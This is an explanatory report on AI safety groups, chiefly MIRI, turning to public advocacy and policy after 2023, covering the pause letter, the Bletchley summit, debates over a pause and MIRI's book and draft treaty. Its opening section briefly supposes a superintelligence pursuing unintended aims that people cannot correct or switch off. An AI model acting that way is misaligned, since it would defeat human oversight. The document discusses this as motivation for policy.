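# AI safety organizations that turned to public advocacy and policy after 2023, and what came of it

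## The situation in 2023 and the decision to turn to advocacy

AI safety organizations are mostly small nonprofits that try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Until 2023 the best known of them mainly did technical research and talked to other specialists. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of scientists and executives later warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Some safety organizations then put public communication, lobbying and policy work ahead of research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit and one of the oldest in the field, did so in 2023. New groups, including PauseAI and ControlAI, formed to campaign for a pause or a ban. These organizations were betting that campaigning could turn the attention of 2023 into binding limits on AI development.

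The worry behind the turn to advocacy is loss of control. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably predict what a system will do in a new situation. If a system came to exceed human ability in nearly every domain (a superintelligence) and pursued aims that its makers had not intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. MIRI (2025) holds that building a superintelligence with present methods would by default kill everyone on Earth, though many who share the worry think this is far less likely.

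Before 2023, AI safety organizations usually worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. MIRI describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, so its audience was narrow. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) included new write-ups on decision theory and news of a summer programme for fellows. It also linked to "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

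Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke crept into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors told to ignore the smoke reacted 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from lack of evidence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows the others have too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

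He argued that AI will have no such alarm. After each advance, someone can reply that the task was easier than people had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Most experts will think the goal is distant until very late, because only people inside the leading project can see how near it is. Sometimes even they can't, as when Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Anyone who waits for a sign that everyone accepts will wait too long.

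The events of 2023 did not amount to an alarm in this sense, because prominent scientists and executives kept disagreeing in public. But those events made it much easier to voice the worry without embarrassment.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million a month later, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), published by the Washington think tank ITIF. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. The 100 million figure for ChatGPT is an estimate by the bank UBS, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Daily visitors more than doubled between December and January.

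In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also asked for policy changes, including a regulator for AI, official tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm. They specified that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026, but no major laboratory announced a pause.

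Yudkowsky thought the signatories had asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME that March, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lowered as algorithms improve, and a record of every specialized chip sold. He wanted states to enforce these measures even against countries outside the agreement and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Later campaigns divide between the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested, which would end once developers met stated safety conditions, and the halt Yudkowsky wanted, an enforced stop with no fixed end.

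A passage in his article anticipates the turn to advocacy. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of arguing with people inside the industry. The article soon came up at a White House press briefing.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry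 Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The statement contains no demand, which helps explain why chief executives and their critics could both sign it and why it obliged none of them to act.

Governments took up the subject in the autumn. On 1 November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration, according to the UK government (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named "issues of control" among the dangers. It encouraged those developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing the risks, but required nothing. Ministers told the UK Parliament about two more tangible results, a new AI Safety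 Institute that would test systems and do research, and a scientific report under Bengio's direction.

The US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine closed-door sessions called AI Insight Forums. Most dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright (Fortune, 2023). The eighth, on 6 December, concerned long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) listed participants including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, a partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a trade union official. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer recalled the letter that had called for a six-month pause, and asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He also told the guests that AI was less inherently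 dangerous than nuclear power in most of its uses.

Afterwards, Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that Senator Mike Rounds spoke of "five or six" bills but declined to name any. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI Insight Forums in review* (2023) said its reporters were not much closer to knowing how Congress would handle AI than they had been six months earlier. The Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who had run the forums, later published a policy roadmap listing areas of consensus that they thought merited bipartisan consideration.

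### The four claims

The unusual public and official attention that followed ChatGPT led to a lot of high-level discussion in 2023 but very little that was binding. MIRI concluded that it should put policy and communications before research, because it expected technical work to come too late and had found the public more receptive than it had feared. Whether that was a good decision depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

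The decision to turn to advocacy assumed that public attention would last or that campaigners could renew it. Much of the interest in 2023 came from novelty, which wears off. People may also keep their opinions about AI but give them no weight when they vote, and politicians respond mostly to that weight, which political scientists call salience. Signature counts are a poor guide to whether attention has lasted. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. It collected 134,015 names, about four times the total for the 2023 letter. That is some evidence that people were still interested, but a signature takes only a minute, and the two texts asked for different things.

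**(B) Campaigning could turn the attention into binding limits on frontier AI.** A developer who exceeded a binding limit would break the law and be punished. Yudkowsky's own 2017 essay gives a reason to doubt that campaigning would achieve this. He argued that institutions which ignore a danger while it is plain but distant seldom respond competently to the next warning, because responding well to a late warning takes the same ability that would have led them to prepare early. If he was right, even a frightened legislature may pass the wrong law or none.

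**(C) This was a better use of these people and this money than research.** Successful campaigning cannot establish this alone, because the claim compares campaigning with research. It could well be true of an organization that had lost faith in its own research but false of one whose research was going well. It also depends on the people involved, since a mathematician who has spent ten years on decision theory may not be the right person to brief a senator.

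**(D) It would not do more harm than good.** Campaigners can lose credibility, antagonize the engineers whose cooperation they need, or raise an alarm so early that nobody listens to the next one. Within days of the publication of Yudkowsky's article, readers raised all of these dangers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people in the field. One commenter had shown the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend took the experts' fear as a good reason to slow down drastically, while another agreed that safeguards were needed but found the article overwrought. The commenter admitted that four friends do not represent TIME's readership, but the second reaction is still a challenge to claim (D), because a person can accept the argument and think less of whoever made it.

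### The ladder of outcomes and the counterfactual problem

Campaigns report many kinds of success, some much more important than others. It helps to rank them from the easiest to achieve to what the campaigners actually want.

1. Attention: press coverage, audiences, invitations to speak. The mention of Yudkowsky's article at the White House belongs here.
2. Opinion: what people answer when pollsters ask them. The Center for AI Safety pointed in May 2023 to a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future.
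3. Endorsements by lawmakers: a member of a legislature publicly backs a campaign's demand. Inviting MIRI's chief executive to a private session falls short of this.
4. Bills: a text formally before a legislature, which Rounds' unnamed "five or six" were not.
5. Binding law: rules in force, with penalties. The Bletchley Declaration has none.
6. An actual halt: developers stop training more capable general systems, and someone can make them stop.

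Early results of advocacy, such as shifts in public opinion, are easy to count, so they fill the annual reports. They are weak evidence of changes in law or company behaviour. A majority may favour a rule for decades without getting it. These changes can also happen in a different order. A government may legislate on a matter that few voters care about, and a company may stop training a model after an accident without a law requiring it.

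A high rung also doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Suppose residents petition the council for a traffic light at a dangerous junction, and the council installs one within a year. The residents will naturally count this as a success. But suppose the town has twenty such junctions, and the council installed lights at four of the ten where residents petitioned and three of the ten where they didn't. On these figures, petitions account for about one light, and the other three would have come anyway. Even that may overstate the effect of petitioning. If people mostly petition just after an accident, the accident influences the council too, and may explain some or all of the difference.

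There is no comparison case to show what would have happened with AI without the campaign. ChatGPT, the pause letter, the TIME article and the extinction statement all appeared within six months, and any of them, or none, may have brought governments to Bletchley. Schumer's reference to the letter proves that he knew of it, but not that he would have left long-term risk out of his nine sessions without it. When several groups have lobbied the same senator, each can truthfully report that it met him before he changed his mind, so adding up their reports counts the same change more than once.

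The problem can hide a campaign's effect as easily as inflate it. A country that still has no AI law after three years of lobbying might otherwise have passed one that shielded developers from liability. The effect of preparation is even harder to judge. A draft bill can lie unused until an accident makes legislators want one quickly. The accident is then the reason a law passes, but its clauses come from the people who wrote the draft years earlier.

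## The arguments for and against the turn to advocacy

MIRI (2024) explained its turn to advocacy in a strategy update that January, written by Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive a few months earlier. He thought campaigning would probably fail, but that anything else MIRI might do was even more likely to fail.

### MIRI's reasoning

Bourgon's argument has five steps.

1. AI systems smarter than people may be only a few years away. When most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years and their mean estimate 14.6 years. One of them said 52.
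2. Researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment in that time. Bourgon wrote that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress compared with what the problem requires, and that most researchers were working on questions that did not touch the core of it.
3. Only governments can gain the researchers more time. They would have to do it together, through an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
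4. Such an agreement looked a little less hopeless at the end of 2023 than it had a year earlier. MIRI used to think it so hard to reach and enforce that a technical solution seemed the better hope.
5. MIRI should therefore put policy first, use public communication to support it, and continue some research.

MIRI's low opinion of research came partly from its own experience. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organization, reported that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan.

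Bourgon cited several pleasant surprises as evidence that the public mood had changed. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. Schumer opened the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios by asking the guests how likely they thought such a scenario was. All of this is attention, the easiest success for a campaign to get, and some of it is ambiguous, because the article's readers included people who came to scoff. But Bourgon only needed to show that an agreement had become slightly less hopeless, and a few surprises may be enough for that.

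The case for advocacy depends more on the claim about research. In the discussion below the update, a commenter who answered for MIRI admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if that claim were false. Another commenter argued that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with the same background assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. Physicists, the commenter said, spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and then special relativity came quickly. This is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but a weaker objection to its decision, because a breakthrough can be possible within ten years and still be a bad thing to count on.

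MIRI also wanted a very long stop. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the aim as holding back frontier AI long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". Soares and Yudkowsky wanted humanity to use the time to enhance human intelligence, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had more hope for present-day researchers.

In case governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon had a more modest aim. He wanted an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided they had to. To stop a large training run, a government would need to know where the chips are and have the power to order their owners to turn them off. It could acquire both before anyone agreed to use them, so a legislator who finds Yudkowsky's fears exaggerated could still vote for an off switch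 as a precaution.

Bourgon also wanted to prepare policies that lawmakers could take up after a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, frightened them and their voters. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, the user robo (2024) gave a reason to hurry in *robo's Shortform*. The people most worried about AI had nothing ready when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation in 2023. robo expected a moment when 40% of people would believe that AI could take over, for instance if another 1% of the population lost their jobs every month, and complained that almost nobody on the forum was working out what governments should do then.

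Only a serious accident can test such groundwork, by showing whether legislators use the texts campaigners prepared. Until then, supporters can explain each year without a law by saying that the disaster has not happened yet.

### The case for staying with research

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the decision, and MIRI printed her objection as a footnote to the update. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that over a longer period MIRI's comparative advantage was in research rather than campaigning. She wanted MIRI to redirect its research towards what regulators need, such as safety standards and sound ways of basing rules on measurements. She hoped to convince government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories with technical and preferably experimental evidence, and expected this to achieve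 more than philosophical arguments to the public. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

Bourgon's argument does not really answer Thiergart. Bourgon thought alignment research would come too late, but the research Thiergart had in mind does not have to solve alignment, only establish what a regulator should measure and where to set the limit. MIRI later went some way towards her position. By the end of 2024 it had a new Technical Governance Team and was doing much less alignment research than before, according to a member of its communications team replying to a forum post by Roko.

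*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers a better reply to Thiergart. It argues for going to the public because politicians fear voters, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and the machines they need are made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. The US government could therefore stop the race fairly easily if this were its top priority. Large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of these people treat it as a very important issue yet. If this is right, a regulator with an excellent standard will achieve nothing without political backing. But a government under pressure from voters may do something useless if it lacks a good standard, so developing standards and building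 public pressure are partly complementary.

Several readers of the update thought the decision would do harm. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another thought it had already demoralized many young people who might have worked on the problem. A third reader, who had also found the news demoralizing, replied that an organization should do what it thinks works and not pretend to have hope to keep others trying. That justifies MIRI's honesty, but losing researchers would still be a drawback of the turn to advocacy, and nobody in the discussion tried to count how many had left.

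Other readers worried that advocates would lose credibility if the laboratories soon announced progress on alignment and the public could not tell whether it was real. Those who had relied entirely on the claim that "alignment is hard" would then look foolish, and might find it impossible to change their message. One critic recalled telling MIRI in 2011 that it was overconfident about its ability to solve alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident in the other direction. He put the risk of doom from failed alignment at about one half and considered that ample reason for a pause, but he feared that mistakes in a large campaign would discredit everyone who wanted a pause.

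The commenter who answered for MIRI replied that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong, and that it should not shade its views to avoid that. The commenter added that MIRI's spokespeople need not convince a minister that alignment is generations away, because a minister can much more easily check that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many of them see a serious chance of failure.

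### Would a pause backfire?

All of these critics could support a pause, but Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought a successful campaign for one would make catastrophe more likely. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, written in September 2023 for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, she described three ways this could happen.

Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers make a system safe, she said, by watching how it behaves, correcting it and trying again, as engineers do with cars and software. If governments froze development at the level of GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already, researchers would have no harder systems to practise on. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general system to study, worked mostly on theory and made little progress, with MIRI as her main example. Bourgon had taken the same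 lack of progress as a sign that alignment is very hard, but Belrose attributed it to doing theory without working systems.

The pause might also end in a sudden jump. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that hardware immediately. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk came from abrupt jumps, because they leave no time to notice a fault and correct it.

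Finally, development would move to countries outside the agreement or go underground, and the people most willing to move would be those who cared least about safety. She did not think a worldwide agreement would solve this. She considered one very unlikely, since a country that stayed out could gain so much, and she feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

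A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that she had assumed a temporary measure in a few countries, whereas supporters of a pause wanted a stopgap on the way to stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that she could not see the difference. The difference is clear at least for Yudkowsky's worldwide ceiling on computing power, which had no end date. Under that ceiling, cheaper chips would not permit larger runs, and the limit would not suddenly be lifted. If governments enforced it everywhere, developers would gain nothing by moving abroad. So the sudden jump and the flight to other countries are dangers of a short pause in a few Western countries much more than of the halt MIRI wants. But Belrose could reply that campaigners do not get to choose the policy, and that governments would deliver at most a short pause in a few countries. Her point about research applies to a halt as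 much as to a pause, though it has weakened with time, because stopping in 2026 would leave researchers with much stronger models to study than GPT-4.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in 2026, though he supports campaigning for a global pause. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes him as arguing that many things that raise the chance of a global pause lower the chance of surviving without one. For example, urging the more careful companies to stop alone, and their worried employees to resign, may draw attention to the danger, but it leaves the less careful in charge if the race continues. Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause will probably not happen and that the world should also prepare for going without one. But he denied that every group must do both, and he thought that most of these actions, in moderation, help with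 both.

Their dispute depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 25%, and gave a very well-executed plan without a global pause at least a 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one country to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone with Alexander's numbers therefore has far more to lose from a clumsy campaign than someone who agrees with MIRI.

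Another objection is that a halt might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) attributes progress in AI to steadily improving chips and the recent flood of investment. Because investors take fright easily, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably bring a long slump that is hard to reverse, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. MIRI also says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. She compares people who worry about it to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will not forget about it. wolajacy's account also seems to fit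 a long delay better than a permanent stop, because chips would go on improving after the investors had left. It is also hard to fear both a permanent stop and Belrose's overhang, in which development resumes too fast after a pause.

### Parties, bad rules and an aroused public

Belrose also expected politics to distort any pause that governments adopted. The question of when to lift it would become a "highly politicized culture war issue", and the public would not understand the main arguments on either side. Party loyalty could then keep a pause going after it had stopped being useful, or end it as soon as the government changed.

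Grace had partly answered this in the summer of 2026, in *AI pause the case for ASAP*. Some of her friends in the field wanted to save the public's patience for a pause at the last moment, when researchers would have the best AI systems to help them. Grace doubted that anyone could time a pause so precisely. She also thought that a first pause would make a second one easier, because governments would have built the machinery and people would have seen that a pause is possible. Commenters brought up COVID-19 measures, which opponents spent years organizing against and which may have left some countries less willing to act next time. Others replied that a stop to AI training, unlike lockdowns, would disrupt almost nobody's life. That is a real difference, but an issue can also become partisan because a few rich opponents pay to make it so. One commenter who worried about this put the chance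 that an early pause would help a later one at about 50%. American bills and elections since then are a better test than the pandemic analogy.

Lawmakers might also write bad rules, especially if they act early. Belrose predicted that developers would find loopholes in any legal definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently. She also expected that officials would have to approve safety research and would slow it down, as drug regulators slow medicine. Grace replied that losing some years of benefits to too much regulation is much less bad than possibly losing everything to too little. She added that even a badly aimed rule will often just slow development, which she would welcome.

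Her reply covers many bad rules but not all of them. A law could exempt the security services and leave them with the most advanced systems. It could also forbid companies to release new models while letting them continue to build more. One of Grace's commenters called such a release ban worse than useless in many ways. Another thought it would do about as much good as harm, since it would slightly weaken the incentive to build new models but greatly reduce outside scrutiny of them. Rules like these may slow little that matters and may persuade legislators that the problem has been dealt with, so campaigners have reason to care about a bill's text as well as its passage.

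Grace describes colleagues who think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake, because the results could be extremely good or extremely bad. She thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a counterexample, an attack that year inspired by the same writings on AI doom that had led Sam Altman to found OpenAI. People in AI safety condemned it, while many outsiders who disliked AI celebrated. According to Transformer, specialists had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. The remedy is to organize more ordinary people rather than to keep quiet, but campaigners are partly responsible for what frightened people do when nobody has offered them anything useful to do. Campaigners can also lose public support that they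 gained quickly.

Some participants in the 2023 debate also thought public pressure would distort the laboratories' priorities. Companies that fear angry voters may spend effort on appearing careful that could have gone into actual safety work.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Claim (C), that campaigning was a better use of people and money than research, and claim (D), that it would not do more harm than good, are easier to judge together. Suppose a donor measures each project by how many percentage points it adds to the chance of a good outcome for humanity. Suppose also that campaigning adds 2 points and research adds 0.5, which are invented numbers and far too large for any single organization. Campaigning then looks four times as good, but if it also provokes a backlash that lowers the chance by 1.5 points, its net gain is 0.5, the same as that of research.

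Each figure for campaigning is the product of two guesses. The gain of 2 points might be a 4% chance that the campaign causes a halt that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the 50 points that such a halt would add. The loss of 1.5 points might be a 30% chance of a backlash, multiplied by a loss of 5 points. The table shows what happens when the donor changes only the estimated chance of a good outcome without the campaign.

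| Chance of a good outcome without the campaign (invented) | Gain from campaigning | Cost of backlash | Net gain | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% × 50 = 2 | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 4% × 25 = 1 | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 4% × 50 = 2 | 30% × 2 = 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

If the chance of survival without a campaign is 75%, as Alexander's estimate of doom implies, a halt can add at most 25 percentage points, and on these numbers campaigning does net harm. (Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, so he presumably disagrees with some of the other numbers.) If the chance is 2%, which is closer to MIRI's view, a backlash can reduce it by at most 2 points. Two donors can therefore agree about how likely a campaign is to succeed or to provoke a backlash, and still disagree about whether to fund it.

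Later evidence can best pin down the chance of a backlash, which would show up in opinion polls, party-line votes and opponents' election spending, although how many points it would take away would remain a guess. Evidence can also narrow the estimated chance that campaigning leads to a halt. If years of campaigning produce no binding rule anywhere, the 4% estimate was probably too high, unless the disaster Bourgon wanted to prepare for is still to come. The value of a halt and the value of alignment research both depend on how a superintelligence would behave, which nobody can observe before one exists.

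## MIRI's record from 2023 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about how MIRI carried out its turn to advocacy comes from MIRI itself. Its plans, budgets and yearly reviews are good evidence of what it planned, did and spent. They are most believable about failures such as missed deadlines, which an organization that depends on donations has little reason to invent. They are also dated, so a reader can compare a plan from May 2024 with the results in 2026.

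MIRI's own reports are much weaker evidence of influence. If MIRI reports that members of Congress learned something from its book, outsiders can't check which members, or what they would have thought without it. Politicians are also usually polite to visitors. MIRI chooses what to report, and its staff write that some of their work needs discretion.

### 2023 and 2024: a plan and a new team

MIRI was poorly equipped for the attention it received in 2023. Rob Bensinger had run its communications mostly alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, who was to build a larger team, didn't start full time until that September. Journalists and podcast hosts wanted more interviews than MIRI's spokespeople, especially Yudkowsky, could give. Mitchell Howe, one of the people MIRI hired to meet this demand, reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that it fell in 2024, just as the hiring was under way.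 This is slight evidence against claim (A), that attention would last or that campaigners could renew it, though it concerns only one organization's press office.

In May 2024 Duleba published the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), which gave MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Her main worry was that legislators, who form coalitions by trading concessions, would weaken any law until it was useless. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood for themselves that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. Convincing them of this is harder than ordinary lobbying, in which a legislator may vote for a bill for any reason. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and laboratories to install the off switch.

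MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them could not judge a technical argument, so MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters whom elected politicians want to please. It did not expect to win over most recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It planned to keep talking to technical people, partly because they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

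Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window (the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed) and save up credibility. She declined because, she wrote, plenty of other organizations already worked that way, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but published weaker versions of their views. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade anyone to take such a drastic step. She acknowledged that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while. MIRI had therefore already accepted the risk to its credibility that worried critics, believing that a reputation for candour would be worth more later.

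The plan distinguished "rock" content, such as a website or book that stays useful for years, from "wave" content, which follows the news. Wave content could lead people to rock content: someone might hear Yudkowsky on a talk show, look MIRI up, read the book and subscribe to the newsletter. MIRI decided to start with rock content: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for what the book had to leave out. It ruled out protests, other grassroots work and demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, because these did not suit its strengths and other groups were already doing them. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck. Duleba admitted it was hard to measure which channels worked, so MIRI would try all of them.

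The communications team grew from two people to five by the end of April 2024, but senior staff and the new writers disagreed about whom they were writing for. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's approach, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The website missed its 2024 launch dates and came out early in 2025. At the end of 2024 Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, already at MIRI, took over some of her duties. Howe writes that some of the staff were disappointed by how little they had published.

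When MIRI (2024) posted its end-of-year update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that it gave barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should prefer it to other groups. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up", and that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. Turning a research institute into a campaign took about a year, during which the press grew less interested.

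The alignment researchers are harder to trace. MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020, well before it turned to advocacy. In the newsletter in 2024, Stewart, another of the new staff, identified Lisa Thiergart as the manager of the remaining research programme. Thiergart had objected to putting campaigning first. In December 2025 MIRI still supported "a small amount" of alignment research in-house. It did not report in either of its last two end-of-year accounts how many alignment researchers left or where they went. This matters for claim (C), that advocacy was a better use of these people than research. The field lost little if they continued their research elsewhere, but more than MIRI's budget shows if they gave up the subject.

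### 2025: a draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team works out how governments could carry out what the communications team asks of them. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compared several scenarios for the years ahead, including a world much like today's with light regulation and one in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow each other's AI projects. The team found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the one in which governments build an off switch and then use it to halt development.

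The team then set out what such a halt would require. A tentative annotated treaty appeared on the website of MIRI's book in September, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check what the chips are used for. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The agreement has no end date and would stay in force until AI development could continue without the risk of extinction and the other dangers it is meant to prevent.

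This partly answers robo's complaint that the people most worried about AI had nothing ready for governments. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that the team had so far concentrated on high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing power, and was "only just beginning" to work on specifics. The open questions included which laws a government could pass now to monitor chips, and what legislation would require tamper-proof checks on their use. MIRI wanted packages it could hand directly to a sympathetic politician. Almost two years after Bourgon proposed the off switch, it had a draft of the final agreement but still needed the smaller bills that might lead to it.

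MIRI is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, which may do only limited lobbying, so much of this work consists of briefings and advice. The team took part in the working groups on a code of practice for the EU's AI Act in 2024 and 2025, where it tried to make the rules cover misalignment. Late in 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General invited Aaron Scher to speak on verification. Others can confirm these invitations. MIRI also says that people in government and at think tanks call the team's papers useful, and that some call the work top of its class, but it does not name these people.

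### The book

The other project of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Soares, published on 16 September. It has three parts: the basic case that AI is dangerous, a fictional story of how a disaster might unfold, and proposals for what to do.

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on its hardcover nonfiction list. MIRI's December account gives no sales figure, and a rank depends on what else sold that week. The authors appeared on CNN, Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts, and Steve Bannon's *War Room*, among other programmes, and MIRI reports millions of views for these appearances. Making and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, but MIRI had not expected to make money from it.

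An unusually wide range of people endorsed the book, including Yoshua Bengio, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Bannon. Their endorsements did not commit them to supporting any law. Nora Belrose had expected a pause to become a culture war issue, and the list is weak evidence that the danger itself had not yet become one in the autumn of 2025.

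Reviews varied a lot. One of the friendlier ones was *Book Review*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. It describes MIRI as betting that the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case plainly. It also says the world definitely needs another introduction to the danger, because well-read people underestimate how little others have heard.

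Shariatmadari (2025) was more ambivalent in his Guardian piece, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He noted that the book lists dangers people had wrongly ignored, such as leaded petrol, but that history is also full of predicted disasters that never happened. Yudkowsky had once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari added that a person can be overconfident and a serial prophet of doom and still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve this prophecy. The failed prediction hurts a campaign more than a dispute about theory does, because a minister who cannot follow the argument can still look up the prediction.

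Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a site on law and national security read by some of the advisers MIRI most wanted to persuade. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* opens with the strategy Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022, supposedly as a joke, of helping humanity "die with dignity" since it was not going to solve alignment. Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on questions that nobody has settled.

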